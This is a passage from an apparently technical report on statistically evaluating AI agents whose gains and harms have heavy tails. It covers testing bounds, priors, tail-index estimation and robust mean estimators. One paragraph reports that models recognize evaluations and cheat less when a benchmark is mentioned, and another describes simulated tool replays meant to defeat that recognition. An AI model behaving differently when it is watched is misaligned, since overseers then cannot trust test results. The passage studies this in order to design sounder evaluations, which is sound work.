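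Fixing the fault behind each failure and then continuing the test does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) gives data from a command and control system whose developers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

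### What prior evidence has to contain

The rule of three uses only evidence from the trial. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 percent confidence means any rate above 3/n would produce a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 3/n. To get a probability for the rate, an evaluator has to start with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed before the trial, and update it on the results.

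Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows almost nothing about a system before the trial. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without one, so the chance of it lasting as long again is 50 percent. If the invented agent made 10,000 decisions without a failure, the observer should give it only a 9 percent chance of making the next 100,000 without one.

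A better-informed observer can claim more, but mostly because of the prior. One simple prior is equivalent to having already watched the system run for b hours without a failure. After t more hours without a failure, the median time to the next failure is b + t. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that needs a median time to failure of 1 million hours and is tested for 1,000 hours without failing. Under this prior, b would have to be 999,000, so the observer must be almost completely convinced before the test starts that the system is reliable enough.

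Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual sources of evidence can support such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, an observer who started out ignorant should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90 percent, so the next system still has a one-in-ten chance of missing its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of a system, and the real system or its surroundings may differ from that description.

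Other Bayesians are more optimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should use everything they know about an event that has not yet happened. In conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method, an evaluator states only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior consistent with it. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), relatively high prior confidence could reduce the road testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount.

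Prior confidence saves a lot of testing only if it rests on good evidence that the rate of large harms is far below the one the evaluator wants to establish. In the running example, suppose an evaluator wants to be 95 percent sure that the agent causes large harms less often than the break-even rate of 1 in 75,000. An evaluator who is already 80 percent sure that the rate is below 1 in a million needs about 126,000 clean decisions, compared with about 467,000 for one who is 80 percent sure only that it is below 1 in 100,000. If the prior evidence is wrong, the trial may not reveal the error. The agent's true rate is 1 in 100,000, and it would still complete 126,000 clean decisions 28 percent of the time.

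Even 95 percent confidence in a low disaster rate may not be enough when the harms are this large. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90 percent chance that the agent's true rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean decisions, the probability of the lower rate rises to about 96 percent. The expected harm per decision is 3 units at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, so the average weighted by these probabilities is about 4.2 units, which still exceeds the agent's gains of 4.

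### Assumptions behind a clean record

All these calculations assume that the trial matches real use and that the system stays the same. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow, so the record is weak evidence about either. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires testing on the same version of the software. Waymo combines miles from many versions because splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part, and it reviews new versions separately before release. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service so far, but it would not reveal a new fault in the latest update.

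The cases also have to be independent. If 10,000 test decisions are 100 situations with 100 near-identical variations each, the effective sample may be close to 100, which would raise the bound from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats independence as an approximation at best, because successive decisions by the same car affect one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number spread out. Copies of one AI model also share their faults, so a single flaw can cause many failures at once.

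A trial may record no harms only because nobody detected them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If evaluators detect only one harm in ten, the upper bound on the harm rate is 30/n instead of 3/n. Salako and Muhammad also show that when logs of a car's failures don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious use of the logs can make the software look safer than it is.

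Finally, the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. Waymo's record avoids this problem because it comes from real use, but the problem is serious for AI models. The last section described a model that cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, and it labeled 99 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not behave differently during one. But if a model always behaved well in tests it recognized, and recognized 99 percent of them, then 10,000 clean tests would provide only as much evidence as about 100 that it didn't recognize.

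Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, since GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1 percent of them as tests. Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage during a replay. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. That figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulating model could also use the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, among other aids.

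## Measuring how heavy each tail is

An evaluator can estimate the tail index α from a system's large gains or losses, but only once some have occurred. A small error in α can change the sign of the invented agent's net value. If its harm tail had α = 1.1 instead of 1.2, large harms would average 5.5 units per decision instead of 3, and the agent's net value would fall from +1 to −1.5, with break-even at α ≈ 1.14.

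### Two limit theorems

The methods for estimating α come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has two central theorems. The first, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If this rescaled maximum converges to a limiting distribution, that limit belongs to one family, whatever distribution the draws came from. Members of the family differ in a shape parameter, ξ.

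The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is about exceedances, the amounts by which observations exceed a threshold u. Under the same conditions, as u rises, the exceedances approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter. Evaluators will usually prefer this version, because it uses every large observation and not just the largest in each batch.

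*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of tail by the sign of ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, the losses have a maximum. The lognormal distribution belongs to the ξ = 0 group even though it is heavy-tailed.

Both theorems assume independent draws from a fixed distribution with a reasonably smooth tail. Shared flaws and software updates can break these assumptions. The traditional remedy for bursts of related events is to keep only the largest observation in each cluster (Belzile and Davison, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, 2026). The theorems also describe a limit, and don't specify how high a threshold must be for that limit to be a good approximation.

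### The procedure

An evaluator should go through the whole procedure twice, once for gains and once for harms.

Measuring how heavy a tail is starts with the exceedance curve, which plots the fraction i/n against the ith largest of n losses on logarithmic axes. A straight line suggests a power law, but Cirillo and Taleb (2020) acknowledge in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that it does not prove one, because other distributions look nearly straight over a wide range.

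The second plot shows the mean excess, the average amount by which losses above a level v exceed v. It is flat for an exponential tail. For a power law with α above 1, it rises in a straight line with slope 1/(α − 1), which is 5 for the invented agent's harms and 2 for its gains. If α is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite, although every sample gives a finite value. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, criticizes Cirillo and Taleb for using this plot on epidemics while concluding that α is below 1.

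The next step is to choose a threshold. One that is too high leaves few observations, while one that is too low lets ordinary cases distort the estimate. A generalized Pareto tail keeps the same ξ as the threshold rises, so analysts usually look for the lowest threshold above which the plots are straight and the estimates are stable. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 selection methods and find that none is clearly best. Most distributions change gradually from their middle to their tail, so there is no correct threshold. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20 observations above whichever threshold is chosen.

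This choice can matter a lot. Belzile and Davison used the methods to estimate the rainfall that occurs about once a century, based on 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua. Methods that fitted a generalized Pareto distribution produced estimates from 108 to 125 millimeters. A second group, mostly based on the Hill estimator, produced estimates from 48 to 348 millimeters.

The evaluator can then estimate α in either of two ways. One is to fit the generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, which means finding the ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable. The other is the Hill estimator. If losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of X/u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the average logarithm is an estimate of 1/α. With k losses above the threshold,

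estimated α = k / (ln(X₁/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)),

and the standard error is about α/√k. Suppose the invented agent causes five large harms, of 60,000, 80,000, 120,000, 250,000 and 900,000 units. With u = 50,000, the five logarithms add up to 6.03, so the estimate is 5/6.03 = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.37. An estimate of 0.83 implies an infinite mean, but the true value of 1.2 is only one standard error away.

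The Hill estimator is more precise than a generalized Pareto fit if the tail is a power law. Belzile and Davison's variances imply that the standard error of α from a generalized Pareto fit is about α(α + 1)/√k, which is 2.2 times the Hill estimator's at α = 1.2. But the Hill estimator always fits a power law, even to data that do not have one, and its estimate changes if a fixed amount is added to every loss. The generalized Pareto fit can detect all three kinds of tail. It seems worth running both and treating a large disagreement as a warning.

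The last steps are to repeat the estimate over a range of thresholds and report how much it changes. Estimates from neighboring thresholds share most of their data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The report should give the threshold, the number of observations above it, a confidence interval and the exponent used. Some authors report α, some ξ = 1/α, and some the exponent of the probability density, α + 1. The agent's harm tail could therefore be reported as 1.2, 0.83 or 2.2.

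### How many large outcomes it takes

The table shows how precisely the Hill estimator would measure the invented agent's two tails if the evaluator knew where each Pareto tail began.

| Decisions | Large gains | Standard error (true α = 1.5) | Large harms | Standard error (true α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.47 | usually none | no estimate |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.38 |
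| 57.6 million | 57,600 | 0.006 | 576 | 0.05 |

Separating α = 1.2 from α = 1.1 by two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.05, which takes (1.2/0.05)² = 576 large harms, or about 58 million decisions. Separating 1.2 from the break-even value of 1.14 takes about 1,760 large harms, or 176 million decisions. A generalized Pareto fit needs nearly five times as many harms as the Hill estimator for the same precision.

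The benefit tail is far easier to measure. Separating α = 1.5 from 1.4 takes 900 large gains, or 900,000 decisions. Confusing the two values also matters less, since the large gains would be worth 3.5 units per decision at 1.4 instead of 3. After a million decisions, the evaluator would have a good estimate of α for gains, but the 95% interval for harms would be roughly 0.5 to 1.9. The expected harm is infinite at the bottom of that range, and the agent is clearly worth having at the top.

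### Where tail estimates go wrong

The most common error is mistaking a lognormal distribution for a power law. Consider a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. On log-log axes, the slope of its exceedance curve matches a tail index of 1.2 at the value exceeded by one observation in 44, 1.6 at one in 740, and 2.1 at one in 32,000. In a sample of a few hundred, it could easily pass for a power law with infinite variance, although its mean and variance are both finite. Extrapolating from the fitted power law would then greatly overstate the largest losses.

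It can be hard to tell a power law from a lognormal, as with deaths from epidemics. Corral reanalyzed Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with at least 1,000 deaths. A power law with α = 0.34 fitted the 43 deadliest, while a lognormal fitted all 72. Corral's simulated lognormal data looked just like the real record. The mean number of deaths is infinite under the power law and finite under the lognormal, and we can't tell from the data which model is right, so an evaluator in this position should report both.

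A tail can also combine ordinary and rare causes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) models an AI warehouse robot this way. Most delays follow a distribution taken from older machines, and a small share come from a heavy-tailed distribution that represents extreme AI failures. Experts choose the size of that share and how heavy its tail is, and both are to be updated as incidents accumulate.

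Estimating such a mixture from data is difficult. Suppose 99 percent of an agent's harms come from ordinary mistakes with α = 2.5 and 1 percent from a rarer fault with α = 0.9, and that both kinds start at 50,000 units. The Hill estimator applied to all the harms would give about 2.5, which implies a finite variance. Yet the rarer fault causes most of the harms above about 880,000 units, and the harms it causes have an infinite mean. A record of 100 harms has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of this fault. If the causes are known, the evaluator can fit each one separately, but only after it has appeared in the data.

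Underreporting of smaller losses can cause a different error. SAS OpRisk, a commercial database of business losses, only includes losses above $100,000. A sharp cutoff like this doesn't distort the estimated tail index as long as the evaluator's threshold is higher. The estimate is distorted when the chance of a loss being reported rises gradually with its size. If that chance rises by 23 percent each time the loss doubles, a true tail index of 1.2 will look like 0.9.

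Old records are especially vulnerable to this. Corral notes that the first half of the epidemic list, which runs to 1813, contains only 2 of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths. Recent records have gaps too. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) uses a database from the firm Advisen, in which incidents appeared an average of 836 days after they were first noticed. Only 2,476 of the database's 53,317 malicious incidents had a known financial loss. Eling and colleagues found no clear pattern of change in the mix of incidents when US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check only covers breaches of personal data in the United States.

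### Losses with a distant ceiling

A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but how much the mean changes with the ceiling's height depends on α. If the invented agent could lose at most 100 million units in one decision, its average large harm would fall from 300,000 to about 245,000. With a ceiling of 1 billion, the average would be about 266,000, which is 8 percent higher than with the lower ceiling. At α = 0.9, the same two ceilings give averages of 619,000 and 896,000, and the second is 45 percent higher.

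Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to estimate the mean when the ceiling is far above anything observed. Call the lowest possible loss L and the ceiling H. The first step is to replace each loss y with

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For losses far below the ceiling, z is almost equal to y, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H. The transformed losses therefore have no maximum, and the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to those above a threshold. The analyst then converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculates its mean, which is called the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

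Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to the 72 epidemics, with the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion as the ceiling. About 25 epidemics had killed more than 200,000 people, and the fit gave ξ = 1.62, or α ≈ 0.62. The shadow mean for epidemics above that threshold was 20.1 million deaths, and the sample average was 13.9 million. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses the same approach for wars and finds a standard deviation about three times that of the sample.

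The estimate of ξ for epidemics has a standard error of 0.52, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the point at which the mean becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 percent, and the estimate stayed above 1. This test addresses errors in the death tolls, but not the small number of epidemics or the ones missing from the list.

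The deeper objection is that the formula for z is arbitrary. In *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (Corral, 2020), the mean death toll for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people ranges from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, depending on how the tail bends as it nears the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives the highest figure because it assigns a surprisingly high probability to epidemics that kill nearly everyone. No recorded epidemic came near the ceiling, so the data can't show which formula is right. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

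The lowest of Corral's figures are less convincing than they look, because they come from formulas that already alter the tail at the size of the Black Death, which killed about 138 million people. But even the formulas that hardly affect the recorded epidemics give means from about 6.5 million to 25.7 million. The shadow mean is a reasonable way to show that a sample average may be much too low, but anyone who uses it as an estimate should also report the results of several other formulas.

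### Measured tails of real losses

Despite these problems, researchers have measured several harm tails well enough to be useful. Eling and colleagues estimated α for cyber losses from the slope of the exceedance curve, with a correction for small samples. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a power law fitted to battle deaths in the 51 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found the data consistent with that fit. The intervals for wars and epidemics below are calculated from the published standard errors.

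| Losses | Source | Observations in the tail | Tail index α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber incidents, in dollars (Advisen) | Eling and colleagues | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Negligent cyber incidents, in dollars (Advisen) | Eling and colleagues | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Negligent cyber incidents, in dollars (SAS) | Eling and colleagues | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
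| Malicious data breaches, in records | Eling and colleagues | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Interstate wars, in battle deaths | Clauset and colleagues | 51 | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.67 |
| Epidemics, in deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 25 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.7 |

All six intervals lie below 2, so the evidence for infinite variance (or for tails that look that way below their ceilings) is fairly strong. Three of them include 1, so they don't show whether the mean is finite. Changing the threshold alone can move the estimate across 1. For losses from negligence of all kinds in the SAS data, α is 1.11 if the tail contains the 353 largest losses and 0.98 if it contains the 1,179 largest. Chen and Wang cite a study of banks' operational losses in eight lines of business, where six of the eight estimates were below 1 but only two were significantly below it.

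How heavy a tail is also depends on the unit. Data breaches have a much heavier tail in records than cyber incidents have in dollars, so an evaluator can't use one as a stand-in for the other. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) had to use such a stand-in, the number of victims. They used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to find more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organizations, and estimated α ≈ 0.74. A lognormal distribution fit about equally well.

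Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data and estimated that one would occur every 206 years on average. When they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the standard deviation of the estimate was 621 years. They estimated that such an event would cost $200 billion, assuming that the biggest event in the data cost $2 billion and that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. Five years of claims can't support a forecast this specific, and the standard deviation reflects what they know better than the 206-year average does.

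### No sound estimate yet for AI incidents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no sound published tail index for the losses that AI incidents cause. The closest attempts measure something other than these losses. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), for example, grades the severity of errors made by 21 language models, and finds that for 17 of them the frequency of errors falls more slowly with severity than it would under an exponential distribution. But its scale has only eight levels above zero, and the paper makes no claim about severity beyond the top level.

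*RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law, with an exponent of about 2.53, to the number of news reports about each AI incident. This number measures attention, and a harmless but funny failure can attract a lot of it. Of the autonomous vehicle incidents that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyzes, 96 percent are rated negligible or minor, and only three are rated "substantial".

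About 100 losses above a suitable threshold would be enough for a usable estimate of α. If α is near 1, they would give a standard error of about 0.1, as long as the incidents were independent and each record gave the amount lost. Until such data exist, an evaluator could use a range from cyber losses, perhaps 0.6 to 1.2, and check whether the decision about the system changes within it. The decision about the invented agent would change, because its expected harm is 3 units per decision when α is 1.2 and infinite when α is 1 or below.

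## Estimating average value and comparing two systems

Once evaluators know roughly how heavy each tail is, they still have to estimate a system's average value and decide whether it is higher than another system's. The usual tools, the sample mean and the t-test, work badly with heavy tails. Several alternatives are more stable, but most achieve this by giving less weight to extreme cases, which may be where most of the value is.

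### Why the usual confidence interval fails

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96·s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and n is the number of cases. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of a large enough sample is approximately Gaussian if the variance is finite.

Suppose a trial of the invented agent covers 10,000 decisions and includes no large harms and ten large gains, of 7,400, 3,500, 2,500, 2,000, 1,700, 1,500, 1,300, 1,200, 1,100 and 1,000 units. The average is 3.3 units per decision, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 5.2, which excludes the agent's true net value of +1. Most trials without a large harm would be falsely reassuring in the same way, because s is calculated from the same sample as the mean and so leaves out the variance that large harms would add.

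The ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the original one. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) cites a proof that this method is unreliable when the variance is infinite, even in large samples.

Even a finite variance does not justify Gaussian error margins at a fixed sample size, because the central limit theorem only describes what happens as samples grow. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that if we know only that the variance σ² is finite, the best general guarantee for the sample mean is Chebyshev's inequality. With n observations, it puts the sample mean within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 5 percent, this margin is 4.5σ/√n, compared with 1.96σ/√n for Gaussian data. At δ = 0.1 percent, the margins are 32σ/√n and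 3.3σ/√n.

### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator's margin of error grows much less than the sample mean's as the required confidence rises. An evaluator splits the cases at random into k groups of equal size, averages the outcomes in each group, and takes the median of those averages. Here is an example with 15 outcomes in five groups.

| Group | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 4 | 2 |
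| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 90, 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 6 | 4 |

The median of the five averages is 3, while the ordinary mean of the 15 outcomes is 8.4. If the outcome of 90 were 9,000, the median would still be 3. The ordinary mean is closer to the true average if outcomes like 90 occur about once in 15 cases, but the median-of-means is closer if they occur once in 1,000.

The guarantee follows from Chebyshev's inequality. In a group of m cases, the average has at least a three-in-four chance of landing within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median can be further off only if at least half of the groups are, and with k groups the chance of that is at most e^(−k/8). Setting k to about 8·ln(1/δ) gives an error of at most

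σ × √(32·ln(1/δ)/n), except with probability δ.

Statisticians call the median-of-means guarantee near-Gaussian (or sub-Gaussian) because its margin of error grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), as it does for Gaussian data. If δ, the chance of exceeding the margin, is one in a million, the margin is 21σ/√n, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 1,000σ/√n for the ordinary mean. But at the usual 95% level, the median-of-means margin is 9.8σ/√n, which is worse than the ordinary mean's 4.5σ/√n. Median-of-means has the better guarantee only when δ is below about 0.6 percent. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller, but the method is mainly useful to people who need very high confidence.

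The number of groups also depends on the confidence level. An evaluator would use 24 groups for 95% confidence and 37 for 99%, and get a different estimate from each. Lugosi and Mendelson note that an estimator with this kind of guarantee requires choosing a confidence level if it assumes only a finite variance.

The method goes badly wrong in a short trial of the invented agent. Dividing 10,000 decisions into 24 groups leaves about 417 in each, and only a third of the groups will contain a large gain. The median group will usually contain none, so the estimate will be about +1. This matches the agent's true net value only because the estimate misses both the 3 units of large gains and the 3 units of large harms, which cancel out. The trial would need about 16,600 decisions for a typical group to contain a large gain, and about 1.7 million for a typical group to contain a large harm.

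### Trimmed means and Catoni's estimator

An evaluator calculates a trimmed mean by sorting the outcomes, deleting the same number from each end and averaging the rest. Deleting one from each end of the 15 outcomes gives 2.8. Lugosi and Mendelson include the trimmed mean among the estimators that can achieve near-Gaussian error, but the share deleted has to shrink as the sample grows. An evaluator who always deleted the top 1 percent of the invented agent's decisions would delete nearly every large gain and get an estimate of about 1, however long the trial was.

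Catoni's estimator, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, keeps every outcome but limits the influence of extreme ones. The ordinary mean is the number θ for which the deviations X − θ add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the θ that solves

ψ(s(X₁ − θ)) + … + ψ(s(Xₙ − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with the mirror image for negative x, and s is a scale of roughly √(2·ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)). For small deviations, ψ changes almost nothing, so 0.1 counts as 0.1. A deviation of 100 counts as only 8.5. On the 15 outcomes, with the sample's own standard deviation in place of σ and δ = 5 percent, the estimate is about 7, so the 90 keeps most of its influence.

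In large samples, Catoni's estimator has an error limit of about σ√(2·ln(1/δ)/n), a quarter of the limit for median-of-means. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that this is close to the best possible. But the guarantee requires either a known variance or a limit on the kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that uses the fourth power of each deviation), and someone evaluating a system with rare, extreme outcomes will seldom have either.

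All these limits contain σ, so they are useless if the variance is infinite. Median-of-means still has a weaker guarantee. If the moment of order 1 + a is finite, for some a between 0 and 1, then its error shrinks like

(ln(1/δ)/n)^(a/(1+a)).

For a power-law tail, a can be anything below α − 1, so the exponent can get arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/α, which gives the same slow rate as the sample mean. Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimator can do better across all distributions with that moment. An evaluator can therefore use median-of-means to protect against very large errors, but will still need to collect more data.

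*Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) extends the infinite-variance guarantee to many averages estimated from the same data. This would suit an evaluator who scores one trial on dozens of measures, but the theorem requires at least 7,000 groups, so it would not apply to most trials.

### What capping costs

Many analysts use a simpler method and cap the data, counting any outcome above some amount c as exactly c. For a Pareto distribution we can calculate what this does to the mean. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its exceedance curve, and capping removes the part of that area beyond c. With minimum m, the mean after capping is

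m[α − (m/c)^(α−1)]/(α − 1).

In the running example, capping gains at 10,000 units lowers the mean large gain from 3,000 to about 2,370. The cap changes 3 percent of the large gains but removes 21 percent of the total value of all large gains, or 0.63 units per decision.

Capping can still be worthwhile in a small sample. In *Assessment of Treatment Effect Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) studied randomized trials in Amazon's supply chain and found that limiting large values introduced bias but reduced the variance enough to make the estimates more accurate overall. For the invented agent's gains, a fixed cap stops being worthwhile once the sample is large enough. In a trial of 10,000 decisions, the capped average has a standard error of about 1 unit, which is larger than the bias of 0.63. With a million decisions, the standard error falls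 to about 0.1 but the bias is unchanged. The cap should therefore rise as the sample grows.

Applying the same cap to gains and harms can reduce one average much more than the other. If the evaluator caps both at 10,000 units, the agent's average gain falls from 4 units per decision to 3.4, while its expected harm falls from 3 to 0.1 because every large harm counts as 10,000. The agent's net value then appears to be about +3.3 instead of +1. A cap can also reverse a comparison. A rival that produces a steady gain of 3.5 units per decision has a lower average gain than the agent, but appears to have a higher one after the cap.

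Trimming and capping appeal largely because they protect estimates from corrupted data. Ignoring the 90 in the earlier sample is right if somebody mistyped a 9, but if the gain was real, ignoring it discards most of what the system achieved. An automatic alert at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once flagged a suspiciously large rise in revenue. Such alerts usually mean a bug, but this one came from a change that had raised revenue by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Both methods treat errors and real extremes alike, so somebody has to check the extreme cases individually, which is usually practical because there are few of them. The evaluator can then correct the errors and keep the real outcomes at full size.

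### Modelling the bulk and the tail separately

Another approach is to use the ordinary average for typical outcomes and a fitted distribution for extreme ones. *Scalable Semiparametric Inference for the Means of Heavy-tailed Distributions* (Lopes, Taddy and Gardner, 2019) makes no assumption about the shape of the bulk of the data and fits a Bayesian model based on extreme value theory to the tail. The paper demonstrates the method on experiments involving hundreds of millions of eBay users.

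In outline, the evaluator chooses a threshold u, finds the share q of outcomes above it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ to the exceedances. The overall mean is then

(1 − q) × (average of outcomes up to u) + q × (u + σ/(1 − ξ)),

provided that ξ is below 1. This estimate can be higher than the sample average, because the fitted tail includes outcomes larger than any observed.

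After a million decisions by the invented agent, an evaluator could place the mean large gain between roughly 2,800 and 3,200 (one standard error either way), a margin of 0.2 units per decision. For large harms, the range for α would still include values that imply an infinite mean. A Bayesian prior can exclude those values, but the estimate of average harm would then depend heavily on the prior.

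The eBay paper on treatment effects acknowledged that an earlier version of this method gave accurate results, but rejected it because its repeated resampling required too much computation to run every day. Lopes and colleagues describe their procedure as fast and scalable. The amount of computation seems a minor objection for an AI evaluation, since running and grading the agent will usually cost far more than analyzing the scores.

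*A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) applies a similar idea to significance tests. It uses extreme value theory for the largest and smallest observations and a Gaussian approximation for the average of the rest. The method is meant for samples that are not very large, including clustered data, where the effective sample size depends on the number of clusters. For example, 10,000 test decisions that are variations on 100 situations would form only 100 clusters.

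### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Comparing two systems on the same cases can avoid some of these problems. The evaluator subtracts one system's result from the other's on each case and averages the differences.

Suppose 1,000 cases include one that is worth 50,000 units to any system that handles it competently. If the evaluator gives each system half of the cases, the system that happens to receive the valuable case gains 100 units on its average. If both systems handle all 1,000 cases and both succeed on the valuable one, that case doesn't affect the difference between their averages.

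If two systems' scores have the same finite variance σ² and a correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n shared cases is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If each system is scored on its own n cases instead, the variance is 2σ²/n. At ρ = 0.9, a paired comparison therefore needs only a tenth as many cases per system to reach the same precision.

Pairing helps most when the heavy tail arises because some cases have far higher stakes than others. It helps much less when the tail comes from the systems, such as when one solves a hard problem that the other cannot. The 50,000 units would then appear in full as a single difference, and the differences would be as heavy tailed as the original scores. An evaluator should report the average difference and list the largest ones. Because AI agents also vary from one run to the next, rerunning both systems on those cases is worthwhile. The evaluator should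 judge the repeat runs separately, because the original runs were selected partly for being extreme.

When two systems have similar tails, the differences between their paired results are also roughly symmetric around the average difference. This removes much of the tendency for skewed samples to give averages that are too low. But pairing cannot reveal a harm that neither system causes during the test. If two agents each make 10,000 decisions without causing a large harm, the test will show no difference in large harms between them, even if one is ten times as dangerous.

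### False positives with long-tailed data

Online companies usually can't run two versions of a product on the same user at once, so they use A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one version. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often the t-test finds a difference in such data when none exists (a Type I error). The paper calls the test "pairwise", but it compares two independent groups without pairing cases.

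One experiment drew both groups from the same real data on how many videos people had published, with 100 users in the control group and 1,000 in the treatment group, and repeated this a million times. At the 5 percent level, a sound test should wrongly favor each group 2.5 percent of the time. The t-test favored the treatment more often than that and the control less often. These two errors largely cancel, so the total false positive rate can stay close to 5 percent even when the test is biased toward one side.

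Small samples from skewed distributions tend to underestimate the mean, which determines the direction of the bias. The smaller group therefore tends to look worse than it is on a measure of benefit and safer than it is on a measure of harm. Platforms often give a risky new version to only a small share of users, so a t-test on harm would tend to favor the new version.

If the two groups are equal in size and have the same distribution, their skewness cancels. Gong and colleagues find that many online measures otherwise need hundreds of millions of users for a reliable t-test. Their correction for smaller samples uses the third and fourth moments of the data. It works well in their tests, but it requires a finite fourth moment, which for a power law means α above 4. The invented agent's tails, with α of 1.5 and 1.2, are too heavy for it.

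### Many small tests or a few large ones

Heavy tails also affect how an organization should divide its testing among candidate improvements. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that testing many ideas on small samples can be better than testing a few on large ones if most of the gains come from rare large successes.

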